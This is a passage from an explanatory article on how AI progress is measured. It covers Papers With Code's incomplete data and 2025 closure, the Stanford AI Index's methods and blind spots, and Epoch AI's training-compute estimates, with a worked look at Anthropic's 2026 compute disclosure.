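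A flat curve is also hard to interpret. Ott and colleagues point out that programs may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, or researchers may be stuck or have lost interest. On a site run by volunteers, the curve may also be flat because nobody entered the newer, better results.

### Missing and wrong entries

Ott and colleagues estimated from their sample of 365 papers that about 291 papers had set a record on the 20 datasets. Papers With Code had records from 95, or about a third. The estimate depends on 14 papers, and sampling error alone could put the share covered between about 20% and 54%. Ott and colleagues also cite an earlier study that judged the site's coverage to be good and found that most of the papers it missed had few citations. Still, if even half the records were missing, a chart could understate the state of the art for months. Several missing small steps would also look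 like one large jump, so gaps in the data may partly explain some of the 241 sudden jumps.

The entries were often inconsistent. Volunteers had typed more than 800 different names for metrics, including over 60 versions of a single one. A program that searches for "accuracy" will miss results listed under "Acc." Blagec and colleagues describe how two experts at the Medical University of Vienna spent several months organizing the data and merging such names.

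Ott and colleagues found 87 metrics for which the data treated a higher score as better on some benchmarks and worse on others. They corrected these inconsistencies before their analysis. Someone who downloaded the raw tables and sorted them automatically could have mistaken the worst program for the state of the art.

Papers With Code collected the scores researchers published and did not run the programs itself, so some comparisons would have been unfair even with clean data. For example, two papers can name the same dataset but test on different parts of it. Wizwand, a site that began with Papers With Code's data, rebuilt its comparisons in February 2026 for this reason, according to Coursera. It now uses language models to judge whether two results belong in the same table.

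In a separate study, the Vienna group compared medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians wanted AI to take over and found gaps in the benchmarks themselves. No benchmark covered documentation or administrative work, which were among the most urgent tasks. EFF had listed some of its missing tests as blank entries, but visitors to Papers With Code could browse thousands of leaderboards without learning that any tests were missing.

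### The closure and relaunch

According to Coursera, Meta closed Papers With Code on July 24, 2025. CSPaper, a forum for researchers, says users had no warning. On July 26, they found that the site's address led to a GitHub page and that the leaderboards and search were gone.

The day before, Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond had announced a partnership with Meta. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The old address later led to its Trending Papers, a page of popular papers with links to their code. This page replaced the part of the site that helped people find code, but not the leaderboards, where visitors could look up the best score on a task.

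The data survived because the team had published it under a license that allowed reuse. The files on GitHub last changed on September 8, 2025, and contain no results from after the closure. Hugging Face hosts a copy.

In a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News (2026), a commenter who said he had bought the site for Facebook and then managed its team wrote that the company had abandoned the original mission and let the resource "rot". He gave no dates or details, but his account fits that of Niels Rogge, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, who wrote in the same discussion that the site was no longer maintained after Meta acquired it.

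Rogge launched a new Papers With Code at a different web address in May 2026. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and he checks the results. He began with important papers he already knew were state of the art, so the early tables reflected one expert's choices, much as Benenson's and Ruder's had. People can also submit papers, and AI adds the topic, the code and the scores.

Niels Rogge (2026) reports in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that the site had about 3,000 results a week after its relaunch. Blagec and colleagues had found 26,495 results in the old site's data by August 2021. Reading papers is no longer the slow part, but checking the results still takes time. At two minutes each, 3,000 results would take one person 100 hours.

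Some of the new features make scores easier to interpret. A speech recognition table can show a program's speed alongside its error rate. For tests of coding agents, the site records the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task. The same model can score differently in different harnesses, so a score listed without its harness may be misleading.

Rogge was still developing the site in August, when *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search on Papers with Code* (Rogge, 2026) described a new search engine for people and AI agents. Rogge's site is a new tracker with the same name as Meta's, which has lapsed.

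## Compiling a yearly report, as the Stanford AI Index does

Papers With Code changed whenever somebody added a result, while the staff of the AI Index collect data for months, stop at a cutoff and publish everything as one report. This gives them time to check their figures and gives readers a fixed edition to cite. But the figures keep getting older until the next edition.

### How the Index began

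The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which asks experts to review the field at long intervals. Eric Horvitz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and his wife Mary endowed AI100 at Stanford in 2014. The first review came out in 2016 and the third in November 2026. Faculty director Russ Altman said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that the group wanted more continuous measurements to go with these reviews.

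Yoav Shoham, a retired Stanford computer science professor, came up with the Index and put together its first steering committee. He recruited Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jack Clark of the Import AI newsletter, who was then at OpenAI. The committee hired one project manager, Calvin LeGassick.

Shoham argued that people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI, because they lacked the data to judge how much was going on. Stanford News compared the Index with gross domestic product and the S&P 500 stock index, which was generous. Economists can add cars and haircuts together because both have prices, but the first AI Index had at least 18 separate measures with no common unit. An experimental AI Vibrancy Index combined some of them. The Index's creators also called it the first index of scientific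 or technological progress, although EFF's notebook had been online for several months.

### The 2017 report

The first edition had five parts, according to *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where the Index is now based.

- "Volume of Activity" covered how much was happening, such as papers, conference attendance and investment.
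- "Technical Performance" covered how good AI was at tasks such as understanding images and proving theorems.
- "Derivative Measures" compared some of these trends with each other.
- "Towards Human Performance" listed tasks on which AI had approached or passed human ability, and discussed why such comparisons are difficult.
- "Expert Forum" printed comments from AI experts, to add the interpretation that the rest of the report lacked.

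Most of the figures that Stanford News picked out came from the first part.

| Measure | Growth | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers published | 9-fold in 20 years | Elsevier |
| Active AI startups | 14-fold since 2000 | Crunchbase, VentureSource, Sand Hill Econometrics |
| Venture capital investment in AI startups | 6-fold since 2000 | Crunchbase, VentureSource, Sand Hill Econometrics |
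| Enrollment in Stanford's introductory machine learning course | 45-fold in 30 years | Stanford University |

These numbers show that interest in AI was growing, but readers could not use them to separate hype from progress, since both attract money and students. If the startup and investment counts covered the same companies, investment per startup had fallen by more than half. The enrollment figure comes from one university close to Silicon Valley, so it may not reflect enrollment elsewhere.

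The list of human-level achievements included chess, the quiz show Jeopardy! and Go. Shoham warned that computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. The technical part drew on EFF's data, so it started with some of the notebook's gaps.

### Nine editions

The staff published editions in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and then every year from 2021 to 2026. There is no 2020 edition, but the fourth came out in March 2021, only about 15 months after the third in December 2019.

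The report grew quickly. The 2019 edition tracked three times as many datasets as the previous one. The staff worked with more outside organizations for the 2021 edition and collected more data themselves for the 2022 edition. In 2023 they added material on training costs, environmental effects, schools and trends in public opinion.

The ninth edition came out on April 13, 2026, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026). It is more than 400 pages long, including the appendix. The page counts below come from the table of contents in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

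| Chapter | Pages | Share of chapter pages |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 56 | 15% |
| Technical performance | 58 | 16% |
| Responsible AI | 45 | 12% |
| Economy | 60 | 16% |
| Science | 24 | 6% |
| Medicine | 33 | 9% |
| Education | 35 | 9% |
| Policy and governance | 37 | 10% |
| Public opinion | 25 | 7% |

The economy chapter is now the longest. Together with the chapters on policy and public opinion, it takes up about a third of the pages, twice as much as technical performance. The first edition, in 2017, already counted startups and job openings, but its evidence on public interest was mostly search terms and media mentions. The wider range suits a legislator who has to think about jobs and schools. Someone who only wants to know what AI can do will find most of the answer in 58 of the more than 400 pages.

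### How the staff make an edition

The 2026 steering committee had 18 members, including all four of the original ones. Sha Sajadieh was editor-in-chief, Loredana Fattorini managed the research, and five other researchers worked with them, two of whom were students. Their work went roughly as follows:

1. They obtained data. Seven organizations supplied it in 2026: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. The staff took benchmark scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements.
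2. They decided which items counted as AI. To count papers, for example, they ran software over titles and abstracts from OpenAlex, a database of more than 260 million publications, to look for any of 2,369 AI topics.
3. They checked doubtful cases by hand. In a count of conference papers on responsible AI, people reviewed those that matched ambiguous keywords such as "bias", while a language model screened the rest.
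4. They wrote the chapters with advice from outside experts, using ChatGPT and Claude to help with copy editing. Both co-chairs of the steering committee contributed to all nine chapters, so the people who oversaw the report also worked on it.
5. They chose 15 headline takeaways for the front of the report.
6. They put the public data and images of the charts on Google Drive. The report's license lets anyone share it, but not distribute an altered version.

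None of the 14 data suppliers from 2017 is on the 2026 list, although one of them, Crunchbase, provides some of Quid's investment data. Definitions can also change with the supplier. Lightcast counts a job as an AI job if the advertisement mentions at least one of more than 300 skills, including "ChatGPT", "Amazon Alexa" and "Interactive Kiosk". It added 24 skills for the 2026 edition, so totals from different editions may not be comparable. Quid finds AI companies by searching business descriptions for words such as "AI" and "machine learning", so a company can be added to the count because it changed its description. The appendix lists these rules, so readers can see what each number covers.

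The headline figure that 88% of organizations use AI comes from a McKinsey survey of 1,993 respondents, 38% of whom worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy, but this does not correct for company size, so the share among ordinary businesses is probably lower.

The report has no single cutoff date. Its sections were of very different ages when it came out.

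| Data | Collection ended | Age on April 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey survey | July 29, 2025 | 8½ months |
| Hugging Face downloads | August 2025 | over 7 months |
| Quid investment data | December 31, 2025 | 3½ months |
| Search for studies of patients' views on AI | February 9, 2026 | 2 months |
| Ratings from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots | March 2026 | a few weeks |

### The biases admitted in 2017

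Shoham and his colleagues acknowledged in the first edition that researchers mostly measure progress in areas where there has been some. A report that collects their measurements may therefore look too optimistic. Grace had worried about this selection effect in 2013.

The 2026 edition describes many more failures. Robots succeeded in only 12% of household tasks. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was right 50.6% of the time and people about 90%. When models were wrong, their median error was about one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people. In a test of planning, GPT-5 solved 15 of 45 puzzles based on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. When researchers disguised the puzzles' descriptions, it solved only 7, while a conventional planning program solved 21 with either version. GPT-5 had evidently relied in part on familiar wording, which an ordinary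 leaderboard would not have shown.

The staff also wrote several pages on the weaknesses of benchmarks, noting that some models have seen the test questions during training and that independent tests can give lower scores than developers report. They still assume that company-reported scores are accurate. This is practical, since seven people cannot rerun every test, but it means the technical chapter may contain the same errors it describes.

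Some of the old selection effect remains in the chapter's opening chart, which compares AI with people on 11 benchmarks. The accompanying text names only two on which AI was still behind, software engineering and computer use, and describes both as improving fast. The chart omits clocks, household robots and planning. Someone who looked only at the chart would get much the same impression as a reader in 2017.

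The staff can also make AI look worse than it is. They wrote that no model had reached the human score of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, which tests whether models learn from educational videos. The leaderboard they used had no models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic newer than GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, though other charts in the same chapter include Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The top score may have been low only because nobody had entered the newer models. Stanford's summary of the report, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), nevertheless listed learning from video among the tasks at which AI lags.

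A passage on faulty test questions may exaggerate in the same direction. According to the text, the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on one benchmark to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But the chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that were faulty. If that is what it means here, the 42% applies only to a small group that software had already singled out, and the share of faulty questions in the whole test is much lower.

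Shoham's other concern was that the first report was "very U.S.-centric". Its counts of startups and venture capital covered only American companies. Later editions have corrected much of this. The 2026 report compares countries in most chapters, its patent data come from offices around the world, and McKinsey's survey respondents were in 105 countries. An online tool compares 36 countries.

China remains the hardest country to cover. Zeki's database of 658,000 AI specialists and its list of 21 countries both leave out China. The investment data cover only private money, which in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. China's government also invests through state funds, which put an estimated $912 billion into AI and other industries between 2000 and 2023. The staff mention state funding in the same takeaway as the private figures, so people who read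 only the takeaway will still see the caveat.

### Headlines and criticism

One of the 15 takeaways is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Under the usual formula, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of votes equal to

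P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The top American model had 1,503 points on Arena and the top Chinese model had 1,464. A lead of 39 points means winning about 56% of the votes, which is a small advantage but easier to picture than 2.7%. The staff got 2.7% by dividing 39 by 1,464, but the starting point of such ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6%, but the models would win as often as before.

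Votes also measure what users like, which may not be what is correct. The report's other results are mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software problems, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 solved 75.8% of tasks and the leading American model solved 76.8%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the 15 best results all used models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Calling the gap between American and Chinese models "closed" is fair for coding in early 2026, but probably too strong for reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

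In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that companies could privately test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best. Even if ten versions were equally good, the highest of their ratings would be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, by chance. Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from Arena improved results on tests derived from it. Critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of its Llama 4 model for leaderboards and perhaps training on test questions, which Meta disputed. Stanford HAI describes these problems and recommends treating Arena as one measure among several, but it based its takeaway about China on Arena alone.

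According to another takeaway, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, "with an 80% decline in the last year alone". For every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved a year ago and 11 are moving now. The likely source is Zeki, which uses public career information. Zeki assumes that people whose profiles have no recent update still live in the same place, so some of the newest moves will be missing until people update their profiles. There may well have been a real drop, but this method would show a smaller drop even if migration had stayed the same.

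The takeaways change further as other people shorten them. Lynch lists 12 and gives AI adoption in the United Arab Emirates as 54%, while the report gives 64%. AIhub lists ten, leaving out those on robots' failures in the home and the thin evidence for AI in medicine. In the report, 73% of experts expect AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs. AIhub shortened this to a positive impact "on jobs", which sounds like a forecast about employment.

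The original wording can also be confusing. The chapter reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, but the best model in its detailed chart solved 76.8% of the tasks. The first two figures are percentages of a human score, which is stated in the takeaway but not in the chapter's sentence about the increase.

### How quickly the figures age

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects, with answers that a computer can grade. Stanford HAI lists 2,700 questions and VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* lists 2,500, probably because the organizers removed some after its release. The best score in the 2026 edition of the AI Index was 38.3%, from 2025. The later scores below come from R&D World (2026) and, for November, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2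 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Best model in the 2026 AI Index | 38.3% | |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | | 74.2% |

Tools such as web search make the test easier, and the Index's figure is probably for a model without them. The four models with both scores in R&D World's table gained between 5.5 and 10.8 points from tools. If Fable 5.2 gained about as much, it would have scored between 63% and 69% without tools, which is 25 to 30 points more than the best model in the Index. Mythos Preview had beaten the Index's figure by 18.5 points in the month the report came out.

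A reader could have predicted an error of about this size in April. If a figure is c months old on publication and the next edition comes 12 months later, its average age while the edition is current is

average age = c + 12/2

For a score from the end of 2025, c is about 3.5 months, so the average age is 9.5 months. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 30 points during 2025, or 2.5 points a month. At that rate, the printed score would be about 24 points too low on average. Most of the report's chapters cover subjects that change slowly, such as patents and university degrees, so the delay matters much less for them.

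The AI Index warns that newer models may have beaten the scores it prints, but news stories rarely include such warnings. One of its takeaways was that AI agents still failed about a third of the time on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. VentureBeat's headline called these test runs "production attempts", which means real work in companies. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded 85.4% of the time, failing only about one task in seven.

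## Estimating what developers do not publish, as Epoch AI does

A benchmark score can be out of date within months, and within a few years the best models may all score near the top of the benchmark. Some trackers therefore record what goes into a model instead of how well it performs. They most often record training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication.

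Training compute has no maximum, so it cannot saturate. It also allows comparisons between systems that could never take the same test. For example, training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which could only read and write text, took well over 600,000 times as many operations as training AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, which could only label pictures.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, lists further advantages of using compute as a measure. Developers can estimate compute before they train a model, and outsiders, such as companies that rent out chips, can check the figure without revealing the developer's secrets. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models trained with a lot of it may be of little concern.

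The practical difficulty is that developers advertise their scores but rarely publish their compute. Someone else has to estimate it.

### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

The best-known early chart of training compute came from a developer, OpenAI. Its *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the compute used to train 15 systems. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, had used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

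A quantity that doubles every d months grows each year by a factor of

annual growth = 2^(12/d)

Doubling every 3.4 months means growing by a factor of about 11.5 each year. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in power every two years, the factor is only 1.4. The first version of the page gave doubling times of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law, which AI Impacts quoted in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

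Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to make an estimate. This could exaggerate growth, because a system may become well known partly for being so large. They thanked several people, including Grace, who had warned about a similar selection effect in 2013.

In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added older systems to the chart, going back to 1959, and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. The chart still ends with systems from 2017.

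In OpenAI's next work on the subject, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* gives similar cases from other fields, such as English-to-French translation, where a design called the Transformer beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. Developers can do more with each FLOP as their methods improve, so a chart of compute alone leaves out part of the progress.

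Alex Lyzhov, a researcher outside OpenAI, added seven later models to the original data in 2021. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months over the 31 months between them, GPT-3 would have used more than 500 times as much. OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but also that it would be a mistake to be confident the growth would stop in the short term.

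### From scattered lists to Epoch AI

By then, several groups were keeping lists of large models. The Akronomicon ranked models by size, and AI Tracker covered what models could do. Jaime Sevilla and eight others had a list of models and their parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns during training. With permission, they added parts of the other lists to their own.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used the result to study 123 milestone systems and divided the history of machine learning into three eras. The last column of the table converts the paper's doubling times to annual growth rates.

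| Era | Models in the estimate | Doubling time | Plausible range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5-fold |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3-fold |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3-fold |

The second and third eras overlap because Sevilla and colleagues thought a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. These models used about 100 times as much compute as others of their time, but their compute grew more slowly. OpenAI's 15 systems came from both groups, and a line from the ordinary models of 2012 to the very large ones of 2017 is steeper than the trend within either group. Sevilla and colleagues gave this as the reason their results differed from OpenAI's.

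These doubling times lead to very different projections. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months gives about 200,000-fold growth, compared with about 1,500-fold for 5.7 months and 67-fold for 9.9 months.

The least certain part of the paper is the slower growth of the largest models. Sevilla and colleagues chose which models belonged in that group by what they called an intuitive decision, then found a statistical rule to justify it. With 19 models in the group instead of 16, the doubling time was 10.7 months, with a plausible range of 7.9 to 25.6. When they fitted one trend to all models since 2016, the doubling time was 6.7 months. Among record-setting models alone, they found no slowdown after 2015. They acknowledged all this and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between large and ordinary models.

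Sevilla and several of his co-authors founded Epoch AI in 2022 and kept adding to the data. Epoch AI now lists more than 3,500 models from 1950 to the present, about 28 times as many as in the paper. *Data on AI Models* (2025), the list's documentation, still gives the number as "over two thousand".

A program searches Google each week for new models, and staff add others they find themselves. Epoch AI aims to include major models within two weeks of their release. It also found models in conference papers, histories of the field and Papers With Code, which it lost as a source when Meta closed the site. Anyone can download the data, which Epoch AI updates daily.

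### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first way starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a language model, the usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from what happens to each token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. It then works backward through the same network to find out how to adjust the parameters, and this takes about four more.

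GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Some newer models use only part of the network for each token, so the formula should include only the parameters in use. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, counting all of them would make the estimate ten times too high.

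The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second. Utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, which is always lower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose that a developer trains a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and a utilization of 40%. The estimate is

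10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

OpenAI applied both methods to several systems as a check. It gave the results in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 10^20 operations.

| System | From model and data | From hardware | Hardware estimate divided by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
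| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.41 |

The AlexNet paper stated that training took five to six days on two graphics chips, and it named the chip model. Amodei and Hernandez had to guess only the utilization, which they normally assumed was 33%. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and all five pairs agree more closely than that. In most cases they also confirmed their figures with the people who had built the systems.

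Both formulas multiply their inputs, so an error in one input changes the answer by the same proportion. If utilization in the example was 30% instead of 40%, the true figure is 2.6 × 10^25, a quarter lower. If three inputs are each twice their true value, the estimate is eight times too high. Independent errors partly cancel out, so three of that size would typically put the estimate off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3.

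Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far off they might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. If a speculative estimate is 10^26 FLOP, the actual figure could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. Epoch AI marks these models with a small question mark on its charts. Developers sometimes say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of tokens, which could mean 2 trillion or 20 trillion.

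These ranges are very wide for comparing two particular models. They matter less for a long-term trend, because compute has grown by far more than a factor of 30. GPT-3 and AlexNet would still be very far apart even if both estimates were speculative.

### Which models count as notable

Nobody can list every AI model, since anyone with a computer can train one. Many of Epoch AI's charts therefore show only notable models. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

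- It improved on the state of the art on a recognized benchmark.
- Other papers have cited it more than 1,000 times.
- It is historically important.
- Many people use it, which Epoch AI elsewhere defines as more than a million users a month.

Another passage on the same site also includes models that cost more than a million dollars to develop. An expensive model that is unpopular and breaks no records would count under this version of the rules but not the other. Epoch AI has to estimate the cost of many models, so an error in estimating compute could decide whether a model appears on the list.

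These rules affect comparisons between countries. Suppose a count for 2025 finds 50 notable American models and 30 notable Chinese ones. The ratio depends on the criteria in several ways, so it does not by itself show that the United States is ahead by five to three.

A model that comes a close second does not improve on the state of the art, so MiniMax M2.5's near miss on SWE-bench Verified would not be enough to make it notable. If Chinese developers often came a close second, a count of notable models would overstate the gap between the countries' models.

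Citations take time to build up, and a model from late 2025 can hardly have 1,000 by early 2026. The total for a recent year may therefore keep rising after someone has quoted it. Products that companies release without a paper are also less likely to qualify through citations.

A search for models may miss some, and it may miss more in some languages than in others. If the count had left out ten Chinese models, the corrected figures would be 50 American and 40 Chinese models, and the American lead would shrink from 67% to 25%. Epoch AI calls its list non-exhaustive for this reason.

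Each model also counts once, regardless of size. For some questions, Epoch AI's list of frontier models is more useful, because it includes only models that were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. A third list contains every model above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold GPT-3 passed in 2020. Because that threshold is fixed, the list includes more and more ordinary models as training compute grows, while the frontier list stays selective.

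The AI Index takes data from Epoch AI, so these rules also influence readers who have never seen the database.

### What happens when developers stop publishing

The main threat to all these estimates is that developers disclose less than they used to. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter and token counts, but when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute. Other leading American developers have become similarly secretive. The methods that worked for AlexNet therefore lack most of their inputs for the models people most want to know about.

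Epoch AI sometimes has to rely on leaks, a model's benchmark scores, or partial information about hardware. Estimating compute from scores is especially risky, because it assumes a relationship between compute and ability. If a developer reaches the same score with a third of the usual compute, an estimate based on the score will be three times too high. On a chart, the improvement in methods will look like a bigger training run.

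Such mistakes can also distort the trend. Suppose compute really grew fourfold a year for four years, or 256-fold in total. If the first estimate on the chart is correct and the last is three times too high, the chart will show 768-fold growth, or about 5.3-fold a year. Random errors tend to cancel out over many models, but an error that mainly affects recent models from secretive developers will skew the trend.

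Total training compute has become harder to estimate and interpret as developers have changed how they train models. They first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict text. Many now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts the model made, so they cannot easily estimate how much compute this stage used.

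Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the example of o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Its reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Adding the two together would therefore give o1 almost the same training compute as GPT-4o, although o1 was much better at hard problems. The compute for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, so it could soon have exceeded the compute for pretraining.

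### Anthropic's statement about Claude

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to Kaplan, this was because better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains in ability than larger training runs had.

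Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for making training data. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he thought a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, which is a threshold in some AI laws.

Kaplan also published data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The data show that progress in pretraining is an unreliable guide to ability too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3 scored 149.

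The statement should be taken seriously, because only Anthropic knows how it trained its models. But Anthropic also has an interest in the subject, since it has argued that compute alone is a poor basis for regulation. Kaplan gave an upper limit only for "most" models, so the largest ones may have exceeded it. Without a figure for each model, Epoch AI cannot use the statement to correct individual entries precisely.

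The statement also does not prove that Epoch AI's ranges were wrong. If Epoch AI had given a model a speculative estimate of 3 × 10^26, the range would have started at 10^25, and a true value of 7 × 10^25 would have fallen within it. But "typically too high" means the errors were mostly in one direction, and wide ranges do not correct for that. Epoch AI had apparently not replied by December 5, the day after Kaplan's post.

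One independent estimator did respond. Vladimir Nesov, who discusses AI training on the forum LessWrong, revised his estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His reasoning can be written with a version of the first formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × r × N^2

N is the number of parameters used for each token, and r is the number of training tokens per parameter. N appears twice because developers usually train larger models on more data.

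| | Parameters in use | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Nesov's revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Cutting the number of parameters by 31% lowers the estimate by 52%, and halving the tokens per parameter halves what is left, so the new estimate is about a quarter of the old one. An error in a model's size matters more when the estimator also uses that size to guess the amount of data.

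Nesov also came to think that Anthropic had probably trained the models with a more precise number format, which makes chips run more slowly. All his new inputs are still guesses, and he chose them to fit under Kaplan's limit, so they do not confirm that limit.

Even a vague disclosure can narrow an estimate. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) reposted the note. If the cost was $30 million and a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second cost $2 an hour, Anthropic could have paid for 15 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, that comes to

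(15 × 10^6) × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is well below 10^26. The price and the utilization are assumptions, but the result would be within a factor of three or so if they are roughly right. Anthropic also told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger. Most of its 2026 models nevertheless stayed under the same line.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed that developers publish more, including how they divide their compute between different uses, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic released its own figures and intends to let independent evaluators monitor them from inside the company. If other developers did the same, trackers, which now depend on what each company chooses to reveal, could replace some of their guesses with data.

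### Chips, data centers and companies

Developers can hide a model's size more easily than a building or a few billion dollars of spending. Epoch AI now has databases on AI chips, data centers and companies, which rely on different evidence than its list of models does.

For data centers, Epoch AI's staff study satellite images and construction permits. Cooling equipment is often visible from above, and its size indicates roughly how much power the building can use. Permits may list generators or electrical connections. If a site can supply 100 megawatts to its computers and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, the site can power about 71,000 chips. An image cannot show whether the owner has installed them all or what they are used for.

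Epoch AI's chip estimates start from makers' sales and shipments. It estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the chips it makes for Google, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that Epoch AI treats as a standard unit. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

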